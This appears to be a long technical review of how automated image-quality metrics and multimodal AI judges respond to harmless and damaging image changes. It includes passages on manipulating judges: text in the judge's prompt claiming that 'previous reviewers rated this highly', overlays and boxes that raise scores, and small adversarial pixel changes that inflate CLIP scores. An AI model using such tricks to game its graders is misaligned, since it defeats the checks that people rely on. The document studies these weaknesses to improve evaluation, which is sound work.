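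When an object was moved, the risk of reversing the order of two systems was 36% with CLIPScore, 37% with PAC-S and 23% with the GPT-5 judge. For upside-down photographs, the risks were 28%, 29% and 16%, respectively. A shift that both systems share doesn't add to this risk, because only a difference between their shifts, δ and δ′, can reverse their order.

This is the risk for a single pair of scores, not for a benchmark average. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, a risk of 36% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.02. Averaging over 10 images would lower the risk to 13%, and averaging over 100 would lower it to below 0.1%. The 37% is therefore relevant to a developer choosing between two outputs, but it greatly overstates the risk for a leaderboard with thousands of images. The paper also describes risks above 70% for a gap of 0.3%, which is impossible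 under its own formula because δ and δ′ are equally likely to be the larger, so the risk can't exceed 50%.

Averaging over many images doesn't remove a grader's bias if the systems differ in a way that affects the score. Suppose the grader gives higher scores when the subject is at the lower right. A generator that tends to place its subject there may gain on nearly every image over one that tends to place it at the upper left, and a larger benchmark would only make the false lead look more certain.

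### Subtracting the instability

Agarwal and colleagues propose a correction that they call invariance-calibrated scoring. For each image and caption, one measures the median absolute change Δ that each family of harmless changes causes, and subtracts part of it from the score S:

Ŝ = S − λ × Σ w_T Δ_T

Here T runs over the families, such as spatial changes and wording changes, w_T is each family's weight and λ sets the overall strength. Suppose a caption scores 0.70, spatial changes typically move the score by 0.05 and wording changes by 0.03, and each family has a weight of ½. With λ = 0.45, the value they chose for CLIPScore, the result is 0.70 − 0.45 × 0.04 = 0.682. They limited λ so that the score's rank correlation with UMIC and FLEUR fell by no more than 0.01.

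The correction halved CLIPScore's median sensitivity to spatial changes, from 5.4% to 2.7%, and lowered the risk of a moved object causing a reversal, from 36% to 15%. Accuracy changed little. On three sets of captions with human preferences, the share of pairs in which CLIPScore picked the caption that people preferred went from 68.0% to 67.2%, from 70.4% to 70.3% and from 64.5% to 65.4%, all within the margin of error.

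The correction may take more computation than the paper suggests. The paper describes it as a quick subtraction that uses sensitivities measured in advance, but Δ is specific to one image and caption, so a new image seems to need its own altered copies. With eight copies, a tester would run the grader nine times instead of once. Using one average Δ for all images would avoid this, but subtracting the same number from every score can't change a ranking. The correction also lowers the score of every unstable image, whether the original score was too high or too low. A tester who has already scored the copies could average their scores instead, as AugCLIP does.

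### Shifts, padding and rescaling

Very small shifts in an image can change the answers that question-answering metrics depend on. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" It answered yes, but after they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no. The probability of "yes" jumped sharply between shifts rather than staying near 0.5. VQAScore and Soft-TIFA use such probabilities directly, so replacing yes/no answers with probabilities doesn't remove this instability.

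Horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, and padding and cropping changed the same shares. Shrinking the picture to 90% of its size changed 8% and 6%, respectively. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to counting questions were especially unstable. Shifts changed at least one answer for 31% of pictures with counting questions, compared with 14% of pictures with questions about the whole scene. A DSG score for "five birds" is therefore likely to be less stable than one for "a beach at sunset".

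Among the open models, shrinking the images changed 8 to 9% of the answers from the two Qwen2.5-VL models but only 2% of those from LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5 and InternVL. Preprocessing probably explains part of the difference, because LLaVA's software resizes every image to 336×336 pixels, which removes most of the rescaling. A rescaling test therefore partly measures the effect of preprocessing.

How bad a change looks is a poor guide to how much it affects a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of multimodal models on pictures altered in 49 ways. The mildest setting of a blur that imitates frosted glass lowered accuracy on one benchmark by about 8 percentage points on average. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion, and mild spatial changes often did more harm than obvious changes in colour or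 brightness. A tester who tries only brightness and contrast could therefore miss a grader's main weakness.

Resolution also matters for metrics that take no text. Perceptual distances measure how different two pictures look, usually an original and an altered version. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) compared 15 such methods on the same pairs of pictures at several sizes. When the shorter side went from 256 to 512 pixels, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.815 to 0.717 for DISTS and from 0.757 to 0.661 for LPIPS-VGG, two widely used distances. The correlation for the main part of the paper's own method, also called JLD, barely changed, from 0.850 to 0.845. A DISTS result is hard to interpret unless the paper reporting it states the picture size.

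Very large generated images far exceed the sizes for which some metrics were calibrated. *JoLT* reports scores at 2048 and 4096 pixels from MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, which rate image quality without a prompt. A rival method, SEGA, scored higher on MUSIQ (40.2 to 34.1), while JoLT scored higher on CLIP-IQA (0.832 to 0.608). The paper warns that resolution and image preparation affect both rankings, and it does not use them as its main evidence.

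With CLIP-style metrics, padding also lowers the useful resolution. *Composed Image Retrieval using Contrastive Learning and Task-oriented CLIP-based Features* limits this loss by padding only images whose aspect ratio exceeds a chosen limit, and only enough to bring them down to that limit. A tester who uses this rule should apply it to every image in a comparison, because inconsistent padding could change the ranking.

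### Noise and compression

Faint noise should leave a prompt-matching score unchanged, and heavy noise should lower it. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) blended edited pictures with random noise and measured how well the results matched the text. Standard CLIP instead gave noisier versions higher scores until the blending weight reached 0.45. The paper is inconsistent about what that weight means. Its formula makes it the share of the picture, but the description of the curve only makes sense if it is the share of noise. On the second reading, a picture that was nearly half noise still scored at least as well as a slightly cleaner one. Ganz and Elad then retrained CLIP to give low scores to unrealistic pictures, and the new model's scores fell as the noise increased. The experiment used an old, small version of CLIP, so the result is a reason to test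 a current grader for the same fault, not evidence that the grader has it.

Saving a picture as a JPEG also changes its pixels. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) tested CLIP as a classifier at several JPEG quality settings. Its precision fell markedly on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 with every CLIP image network tested, and much less on STL-10. Saving altered copies in a lossless format such as PNG keeps a robustness test from measuring the effect of compression along with that of the intended change.

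Developers can also train a grader to ignore such changes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a preference model trained on about 5 million pairs of human votes, with added noise and random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. A tester should then include changes that the training left out, such as shifts and rescaling. A model that learns to ignore brightness may also fail to penalize a badly overexposed picture.

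### Stable scores that are wrong

If a harmless change to an image alters its score, at least one of the two scores is wrong, but the test can't show which. If both scores contain the same error, it goes undetected. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how often stable answers are wrong with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 78.7% of the questions correctly. Its answer stayed the same under visual changes in 71% of cases, and 12% of those stable answers were wrong. These figures imply an accuracy of about 56% for the unstable cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two options offered. Images with unstable answers are therefore good candidates for human inspection, but a person should also check some with stable answers.

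A grader that passes these tests can still be fooled by changes chosen to raise its score. Ganz and Elad altered pixel values by at most 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, choosing the changes for each picture that would raise its CLIP score. On the scale that Zhang and Wan used, pictures that nobody had edited to match the text rose from 27.4 to 35.5, above the 30.3 that successfully edited pictures had scored. This rise of about 8 points is eleven times the average effect of adding 1 to every pixel. A generator trained on the score can also find such changes, but a tester who tries a few ordinary alterations will probably miss them.

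### What to report

A tester should keep every image's score before and after each change, because an average can hide most of the changes in individual scores. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this for image classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*. If h is the share of answers that go from right to wrong and r is the share that go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by h − r. The share of answers that change is h + r + w, where w is the share that go from one wrong answer to another. With h = 10%, r = 9% and w = 3%, accuracy falls by one percentage point, although 22% of the answers changed.

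For a grader's scores, four figures cover most needs:

- the mean signed change, which shows whether the alteration raises or lowers scores in general
- the mean absolute change, which shows how far a single score can be trusted
- the largest change, with the number of images tested, since a larger test will usually find a worse case
- the flip rate, the share of image pairs whose order reverses.

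To find the flip rate, the tester scores two images A and B for the same prompt, applies the same change to both and scores them again. A pair counts as flipped if J(p, A) − J(p, B) and J(p, A′) − J(p, B′) have opposite signs. The rate depends heavily on how close the original scores were, so the tester should also report the typical gap between those scores. When the purpose is to rank generators, the tester should also report the signed change in score for each generator and whether the final order changed.

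Testing more alterations of an image raises the chance that at least one changes the result. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, each type of alteration changed the answer for at most about 24% of images, but about 38% of images had a changed answer under at least one type. Reports should therefore give both the share of altered copies with a changed result and the share of images whose result changed at least once, and state how many altered copies each image had.

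The extra cost is one grader run per copy, so four altered copies of 1,000 images need 4,000 runs.

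## Harmless changes: tests of prompted judges

Unlike embedding metrics, prompted judges can be swayed by misleading information in their instructions, and they may return a different score when the same request is repeated. Agarwal and colleagues included one prompted judge in their tests of moved and upside-down objects, but two other studies examine only such judges. One found that cosmetic changes usually raise scores, and the other found that they more often lower them.

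### Scores that rise after a cosmetic change

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built FRAME, a set of 500 generated images with 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. To get a range of quality, they often changed details of the prompt before generating the image. For example, a judge might have to score a picture of four flamingos in a rainforest against the original prompt for three flamingos in a meadow.

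Eight judges scored every image from 0 to 5 before and after each change. Four were OpenAI models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1, and four were open models. The researchers adjusted the brightness and the gamma (which mainly affects midtones), added black borders, drew boxes around objects, and applied a beauty filter to pictures of people. They also wrote text on the pictures, either the phrase "Reference Image", a keyword from the prompt, or the whole prompt.

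The paper reports the results mostly as percentages, which exaggerate changes to low scores. Boxes raised GPT-4o's average score for animals by 77.9%, from 0.67 to 1.19, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Writing the whole prompt on the animal pictures raised LLaVA-1.5's average by 109.6% and LLaVA-OneVision's by 43.9%, but LLaVA-OneVision's rise was larger in points, at 1.39 against 0.91.

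Writing the whole prompt on the picture had the most consistent effect, raising the average score in all 40 combinations of judge and domain. The rise was only 0.07 to 0.12 points with GPT-4.1. Boxes raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes by 0.91 points but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average in three of the four domains where the researchers used them.

Text on an image also affected choices between two images. Hwang and colleagues generated a second image from each original's prompt and asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose between the two, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five domains, the model chose the originals no more often than the second images. After the researchers wrote the prompt on the originals, the model chose them more often in all four.

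### What the success rates mean

Hwang and colleagues count a change as a successful attack if it raises a domain's average score by any amount. GPT-4o-mini looked the most robust by this measure, with rises in 22 of 34 combinations of domain and change, or 64.7%. But random variation would raise the average about half the time even for a single altered version with no real effect.

The rate expected by chance is even higher because the researchers searched for effective settings. For each judge and domain, they tried 16 strengths of brightness and gamma, seven border widths and five text positions, and reported the "most impactful" one. Suppose that this means the setting with the highest average, and that no setting has a real effect. The original average is then one of k + 1 noisy numbers, where k is the number of settings, and it is the highest of them only once in k + 1 times. Hence

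P(success by chance) = k / (k + 1)

This is 83% for text, 88% for borders and 94% for brightness and gamma. Boxes and the beauty filter had only one setting each, so their figure is 50%. Over all 34 combinations, the expected number of successes is about 28, or 82%. GPT-4o-mini had fewer, so its success rate is not evidence that cosmetic changes generally raise its scores.

Chance can't easily explain the largest effects, such as GPT-4o's response to boxes. It may well explain some of the small ones, but the study doesn't show how much a judge's scores vary when it scores the same image repeatedly, so we can't tell which. If those repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two averages over 100 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Many of GPT-4.1's reported changes are about that size.

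The researchers also did not check that the changes were harmless. Their strongest brightness setting was a factor of 2.3. If this multiplies the pixel values, as brightness tools usually do, every value above 110 reaches the maximum of 255, and much of the picture turns white. The beauty filter used GFPGAN, a tool for restoring damaged faces, and may have repaired malformed faces. The judges' instructions mention quality, so a higher score for a repaired face could be correct. But the filter changed the judges' average scores by at most 0.15 points, raising them for four judges and lowering them for the other four.

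### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Hwang and colleagues tested whether either of two alternative instructions would make GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, less sensitive to harmless changes. One told it to disregard superficial or stylistic changes that don't affect how well the image matches the prompt, and the other asked it to reason step by step before giving a score.

| Instructions | Average for original images | Average rise over seven changes |
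|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Warning about superficial changes | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.72 | 0.09 |

Neither alternative helped on average. With black borders, step-by-step reasoning barely changed the rise in points, from 0.14 to 0.13. The percentage rise fell from 10.4% to 7.4%, mainly because the original score was higher. The comparison even favours the alternatives, since the researchers had chosen the settings for their effect under the standard instructions.

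### A design with two noise floors

In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) ran a more careful test with EditJudgeBias, their benchmark of 1,196 edited images. The judge receives the original image, the editing instruction and the result. It gives three scores from 1 to 10, for how well the edit follows the instruction, how good the result looks, and how intact the rest of the picture is. The five judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore, which ran on GPT-4o.

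The researchers introduced 13 possible distractions, which they call cues, and fixed the strength of each:

- Six affect the whole picture or its frame: 20% more saturation, 20% more brightness, a warm aesthetic filter, a black border, a "Reference Image" watermark, and a word from the instruction along the top edge.
- Four relate to the edited area: a red box around it, a magnified inset of it, a caption stating the instruction, and an unrelated sticker placed away from it.
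- Two alter the judge's instructions, by naming the model that made the edit or by claiming that earlier reviewers rated it highly.
- One swaps the order of two images that the judge compares.

To measure the judges' own variation, Huang and colleagues repeated the request for 200 unaltered edits. They also made a "sham" change by saving each edited image as a high-quality JPEG. Both give a mean absolute change in score. The researchers resampled the images 2,000 times to see how much this mean varies, and took the 20th percentile as the floor, F. A cue passes the noise criterion if L, the lower end of the 95% interval for its own mean absolute change, is above both floors:

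L > max(F_sham, F_repeat)

The table shows how the sticker affected the score for keeping the rest of the picture intact, in points on the ten-point scale.

| Judge | Mean absolute change | Sham floor | Repeat floor | Mean signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.95 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −1.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.51 | −1.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.64 | 0.37 | 0.34 | −1.43 |
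| VIEScore | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.45 |

For GPT-5.5, the lower end of the interval must exceed 0.91. With about 600 edits, the interval should extend only 0.1 to 0.2 points below the mean of 1.95, so the sticker passes easily. For Gemini, the mean is just 0.07 points above the higher floor, so the sticker probably fails.

Yet the sticker lowered Gemini's score by 1.46 points on average. The noise criterion can miss a strong bias in a noisy judge because it uses absolute changes, where random rises and falls don't cancel.

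Gemini's floors are also strangely high. Saving the image as a JPEG changed Gemini's instruction-following score by about 1.75 points, but increasing the saturation, a more visible change, moved it by only 0.82. Gemini's noise probably differed between batches of requests. A tester can guard against this by mixing original, altered and repeated images in the same batch.

Noise complicates another large study too. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models as judges of written answers to questions about pictures. In one test, they rotated or flipped each picture and then made seven to nine further changes to properties such as colour and sharpness. If y is the original score out of 10 and y′ the new one, their measure of stability is

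1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The average stability was 0.835, which means a change of about 1.2 points for an answer that first scored 8. But the average variance between repeated runs was 0.8. If this is in squared score points, two runs on the same picture would differ by about 1 point on average, so noise could account for much of the instability. LLaVA-Critic-7B's result is easier to interpret because its repeated runs didn't vary, but its stability was only 0.869. Even then, a lower score may be fair, since flipping a chart makes its labels hard to read.

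### Checking that the changes were harmless

Huang and colleagues used three multimodal models as validators, asking them whether each cue had changed the quality of the edit. To test whether these validators could detect real damage, they blurred some edits and undid others partly or completely, with 93 examples of each kind. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 91 of the blurred edits and 88 of the completely undone ones. GPT-4o-mini detected 83 of the blurred edits but only 3 of the completely undone ones, and GLM-4V detected 28 of the completely undone ones. Only Gemini could therefore reliably detect a missing edit, and it was also one of the five judges.

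Annotators checked 30 examples of each of the ten cues that alter the image. For five of these cues, the researchers mixed in sham examples and hid which was which. Among these five, the annotators found that the inset had damaged 2 of 30 edits and the other four cues had damaged none. Including answers of "slightly" raised the inset's count to 11 of 30, and the researchers left the inset out of their totals. With only 30 examples per cue, a cue that damages 10% of edits would still show no damage about 4% of the time.

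The wording of the question put to annotators matters more than the sample size. They judged only whether the cue changed how well the editing task was done, and they were told to ignore overlays. Their answers support the claim that the score for following the instruction should stay the same, but they don't cover the other two scores. The instruction didn't ask for an unrelated sticker, so a judge may be right to lower the score that measures whether the rest of the picture was kept intact. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some such penalties may be legitimate.

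The sticker also lowered the instruction-following score by 0.63 to 1.04 points, depending on the judge. This is stronger evidence of bias because the sticker lies outside the edited area.

### Which cues move the scores

Here too, the size of a visual change was a poor guide to its effect on scores. Extra saturation did not pass the noise criterion for any judge or score. The sticker, which covered at most 4% of the picture, changed every score from every judge more than any of the six whole-picture cues did. Excluding the inset, half of the tests on the instruction-following score passed the noise criterion, as did 34 of 55 for visual quality and 32 of 55 for keeping the rest of the picture intact.

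Misleading text in the instructions also changed the judges' results. The sentence "previous reviewers rated this edit very highly" raised all three scores with all five judges, by 0.21 to 0.69 points. In comparisons of two edits, when Huang and colleagues told the judge that 90% of people preferred the edit that people had actually rejected, agreement with the human choices fell by 19 to 29 percentage points. A judge's instructions should therefore leave out earlier ratings.

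To check whether the cues affected some images more than others, Huang and colleagues measured how each cue changed the rank correlation between judges' scores and human ratings. The correlation changed significantly in 34 of 165 comparisons, and it fell in 33 of those. The red box lowered it most consistently across the two sets of human ratings, although it directs attention to the edit and so might have been expected to help.

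They also tested how much a cue could distort a leaderboard. When only one editing model's images carried the added word, that model moved an average of 1.5 to 3.6 places on a leaderboard of 17, depending on the judge. The top model changed at least once with every judge. On a separate leaderboard of eight models, the average move was less than one place and the top model never changed.

### Why the two studies disagree

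Both studies found that text and marks can affect scores more than small changes in tone do, but they often disagree about whether the scores rise or fall. VIEScore ran on GPT-4o, so its results can be compared with those of one of the judges that Hwang and colleagues tested.

| Change | GPT-4o in Hwang and colleagues, range across domains (0 to 5) | VIEScore in Huang and colleagues, following the instruction (1 to 10) |
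|---|---|---|
| More brightness | −0.02 to +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Black border | −0.07 to +0.15 | −0.26 |
| "Reference Image" | −0.08 to 0.00 | +0.01 |
| One word from the prompt or instruction | −0.01 to +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Whole prompt or instruction | +0.05 to +0.50 | +0.39 |
| Boxes | +0.07 to +0.91 | +0.03 |

Adding the whole prompt or instruction raised the score in both studies, while adding "Reference Image" had little effect in either. The results conflict most clearly on boxes, which greatly raised some of GPT-4o's scores for generated images but barely changed VIEScore's rating for following the instruction. With the four newer judges, a box lowered the instruction-following rating by 0.26 to 0.39 points.

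The most likely reason is that the judges had different tasks. A judge of a generated image can compare it only with the prompt, so a box or a caption can look like evidence that an object is present. A judge of an edit also has the original picture, so anything the instruction didn't request can look like an error. The starting scores also matter, because GPT-4o gave the animal pictures only 0.67 out of 5 on average, which left much more room to rise than to fall. Hwang and colleagues also searched for effective settings, whereas Huang and colleagues used fixed ones.

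A tester therefore can't assume that a border or a caption will change scores the same way in a new task. The test needs to use the same instructions and kinds of images as the real evaluation.

### The order of the images

Swapping the order of two images changes neither image, so it is a harmless change. In tests by Huang and colleagues, however, the swap reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's choices, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the request in the same order. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most stable judge under swapping and kept its choice in 90% of pairs, although its single scores had moved more than any other judge's. Kimi K2.5 had the steadiest single scores but was only the third most stable under swapping, so a judge that passes one of these tests may still fail the other.

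Average accuracy can hide how much a judge's choices depend on the order of the images. *EditReward* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the better edit 55.28% of the time when that edit was on the left and 50.16% when it was on the right. The gap shows a preference for the left side, but not how many individual choices depend on the order.

A common remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and keep only the choices that agree. With GPT-5.5, this reduced the share of pairs with a winner from 93% to 81%, and accuracy on those pairs rose from 84.5% to 89.0%. Some of the gain probably comes from dropping the hard pairs. With Qwen3.5-Plus, only 31% of pairs kept a winner and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 36.7%, so a judge can give the same answer in both orders and still be wrong.

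Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, propose a method called Swap-Pair that uses the strength of each preference rather than just the choice. It works with the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Suppose that the log-odds for image x over image y are d + b when x comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is the real preference and b is the advantage of coming first. Adding them removes the advantage:

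(d + b) + (d − b) = 2d

If d is 0.5 and b is 1, the judge chooses x in one order (1.5) and y in the other (−0.5). A rule that keeps only matching choices would discard this pair, but the two scores sum to 1.0, which favours x. The method needs access to the model's answer probabilities, and it assumes that the advantage of coming first is the same for both orders.

Swap-Pair also avoids a problem that arises when a judge picks the best of several images in one request. With eight images and Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, reordering the images changed the top choice in 62.5% of groups. Adding a worse image could also change the winner. Chang and colleagues took sets of three good images and tried adding up to fifty different worse images, one at a time. In 40.1% of sets, the winner depended on which image they added. To measure how much the winner varied from noise alone, they repeated the test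 with fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image, and the winner varied in 9.0% of sets. With Swap-Pair, the difference between these two rates fell from 31.1 percentage points to 1.4.

Swap-Pair needs 56 requests to compare eight images, because they form 28 pairs and each pair needs two requests. Scoring each image alone takes eight requests, and showing them all together takes one. However, the images that Swap-Pair picked achieved 64.2% of the largest possible gain in HPSv2.1, a separate preference model, compared with 43.1% for those picked by scoring each image alone.

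### When a change of style is harmless

A small change of style is usually harmless if the prompt doesn't mention style. The aesthetic filter in the study by Huang and colleagues raised the contrast slightly, warmed the colours and sharpened the picture. No judge's average for any score changed by more than 0.24 points. But when the editing instruction concerned properties that the filter changes, Gemini's total for the three scores fell by 1.37 points, compared with a rise of 0.37 for the other edits. The fall may be correct, because the filter can undo or exaggerate what the user asked for.

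Beauty is harder to classify, because people don't fully separate it from quality. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked about fidelity and quality.

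Preference models show a similar bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of five models, at 0.68 for HPSv2.1 and 0.64 for PickScore. The exception was ImageReward, which was trained on data from raters whose instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. A beauty filter is therefore a harmless change for a judge that should only check whether a picture shows a nurse reading a book, but not for a model that predicts what people like. Human raters can confirm that the change is harmless only if they answer the same narrow question, because their own bias would affect their answers to a general question about quality.

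If the prompt asks for a style, the grader should reward it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 photo captions to request features that people usually dislike, such as blur, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. They generated a picture from each version of the caption and tested whether graders preferred the picture that fitted the rewritten caption better. CLIP was right for 91.3% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat for 85.3%, but the preference model HPSv3 was right for only 38.1%. Since a plain CLIP model did well, the requests were not too hard to recognise. GPT-5-Chat's score may be somewhat too high because another prompted judge supplied the correct answers, although that judge's ratings agreed well with people's.

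The same bias appeared with 2,928 real photographs that used effects such as deliberate blur or film damage. For each one, Guo and colleagues gave HPSv3 the photograph, a clean generated picture of the same subject, and a prompt that described the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

Such a bias can spread to a generator trained on the scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a model that drifted towards photorealism even when prompts asked for a cartoon. The remedy was to compare each new picture with one the original model had made from the same prompt, and penalise the drift.

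Full restyling, such as turning a photograph into a watercolour, changes almost every pixel and often some of the content. A single overall score can't show whether a judge handled it correctly. *StyleJudge* (2026) therefore separates style (SF), preserved content (CP) and rendering quality (RQ), each from 1 to 10, and combines them with this rule:

score = min(RQ, CP) if RQ ≤ 3 or CP ≤ 3; otherwise SF

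A convincing watercolour that has lost half the objects might score 9 for style, 2 for content and 8 for rendering, so its final score is 2. The rule follows human annotators, who treated lost content or bad rendering as a failure that good style couldn't offset.

Separate scores for content and style also allow a robustness test. If a tester restyles a picture and people confirm that every object is still there, the content score should stay the same while the style score changes. The style score may be less reliable than the content score. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.34 for style, compared with 0.50 for whether the requested objects were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar gap. Both models are old, and many raters marked style as not relevant to the images, which left fewer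 ratings to compare.

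## Damaging changes: does the score fall when the image gets worse?

A grader that gives every image the same score passes every test of harmless changes, and some real graders come close to doing so. *GridWM-Judge* (2026) tested 13 multimodal models on pictures from simple grid-based games. The models had to decide whether a computer-controlled player had completed a task, such as opening a door. The weaker models gave the same verdict almost every time, which made their judgments look stable.

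*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, paired each successful run with a failed one. The failed run was made by changing one thing in the game and replaying the same actions, which then no longer worked. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether it saw the pictures as one storyboard or as separate images, but it accepted only 1 of 18 successful runs. Given storyboards, Qwen3-32B accepted every run, including the failures.

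Zhang and colleagues count the pairs in which the judge accepts the successful run and rejects the failed one. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0%, and one that tosses a coin for each run scores 25%. On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9%. Poor vision explains part of these low scores. In a separate test on 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's score rose from 47% to 77% when it received a written description of the game instead of pictures. These rates don't carry over to image grading, because grid games look nothing like generated photographs, but the same method can be used with a correct image and a damaged copy in place of the two runs.

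### Errors that frontier judges miss

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test of prompted judges. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has over 4,000 human-checked pairs, each made up of an original output and an altered copy. The alterations cover 39 kinds of error and one group of harmless edits. More than half of the pairs (2,363) are generated images, and the rest are written answers to questions about images.

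To make the image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro Image generated pictures for 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction for adding one error to each picture, and the image model carried it out. In one pair, the word "Breathe" on a foggy window became "Braethe". In another, a bowling ball rests on a trampoline that stays flat. Annotators threw out errors that were too obvious, so the results describe subtle errors. A judge would presumably miss a smaller share of the errors in an ordinary batch of images.

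The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Khan and colleagues asked them to rate one image from 1 to 5, to choose the better of two images, or to rate an image with the original as a reference. When rating one image at a time with plain instructions, the judges missed 46 to 55% of the errors in generated images. They missed 22 to 30% when they had a reference. When comparing two images, they missed 32 to 36% with plain instructions and 18 to 26% when they judged each of several set axes, such as accuracy and completeness.

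These rates are not strictly comparable, because a miss has a different meaning in each design:

- For single ratings, it means that the score stayed the same, so even a score that rose counts as a detection.
- For comparisons, it means that the judge failed to choose the original alone. The researchers showed each pair in both orders.
- For ratings with a reference, it means that the damaged image got a perfect 5. A strict judge that never gives a 5 would therefore miss nothing.

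Asking about several axes also makes random variation more likely to be mistaken for a detection, because an error counts as detected if the result changes on any relevant axis.

The choice of reference also affected the results. In the main test, the reference was the original picture before the researchers damaged it, so the task became spotting the difference. When they used a different correct picture, misses fell from 22% to 16% for Gemini and from 28% to 17% for Qwen. Khan and colleagues conclude that varied references help judges of images. But a judge may give fewer perfect scores to any image that looks unlike its reference, which would lower the miss rate without better detection. Results for harmless edits with the new references would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them.

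Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to detect in single ratings and in comparisons. Incoherent scenes, such as a cartoon bridge in a realistic forest, were the easiest. When a reference was provided, errors in written text were particularly hard to detect.

Giving the judges more reasoning did not reliably help. For single ratings, a medium reasoning budget worked best, and judges with a high budget missed many errors. For comparisons, larger budgets generally made the results worse. The judges sometimes described an error in their written explanation without lowering the score, but counting those cases as detections improved the results only slightly.

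### Catching errors and ignoring harmless edits

The 519 harmless image edits in FOCUS help show how much of this detection is a response to errors rather than to any edit. A judge that reacted at random to 80% of all edits would miss only 20% of errors, but it would also ignore only 20% of harmless edits. A useful judge should react to a much smaller share of harmless edits than of errors. The table gives the share of errors missed and the share of harmless edits ignored for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed the fewest errors in most of the image tests.

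| Way of asking | Errors missed | Harmless edits unaffected | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, plain instructions | 46.2% | 54.7% | +8.5 |
| One image, set axes | 33.0% | 43.3% | +10.3 |
| One image with a reference | 21.7% | 30.4% | +8.7 |
| Two images, plain instructions | 31.5% | 27.1% | −4.4 |
| Two images, set axes | 17.7% | 14.2% | −3.5 |

With plain single ratings, Gemini's score changed for 54% of the errors and 45% of the harmless edits, a small gap but larger than chance would explain with this many images. Comparison on set axes caught far more errors but also reacted to 86% of the harmless edits. Khan and colleagues recommend it as the most reliable method, but it is the most reliable only in that it misses the fewest errors. They tried four sets of instructions for comparisons with each of the four judges, and in all 16 cases the judge reacted to harmless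 edits at least as often as to errors.

A judge reacts more when it compares two images than when it rates each one separately, because even a small difference can decide a comparison. Suppose a judge would rate two images 4.4 and 4.1 on a finer scale. If it can only give whole numbers, both images get a 4 and the difference disappears, but in a side-by-side comparison the first image wins. The stronger reaction helps if the difference is a misspelled word, but not if it is a change the prompt allows.

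The instructions offered "both equally good" and "both unacceptable" as verdicts, so the judges weren't forced to choose one image. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge forced to choose will prefer one image even when both are equally good. Allowing ties is not enough, though, and a second set of instructions with added rules, including one for equally strong images, had mixed results. With these rules, the share of harmless edits left unaffected rose from 27% to 31% for Gemini and from 29% to 30% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 35% to 31% for Claude and from 20% to 18% for Qwen.

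Swap-Pair measures how strongly a judge prefers one image, so a tester could instead declare ties afterwards by counting any preference below some threshold as a tie. Raising the threshold would count more harmless edits as ties, but also more real errors. This can only help if the judge's preferences are stronger for real errors than for harmless edits, and FOCUS did not measure whether they are.

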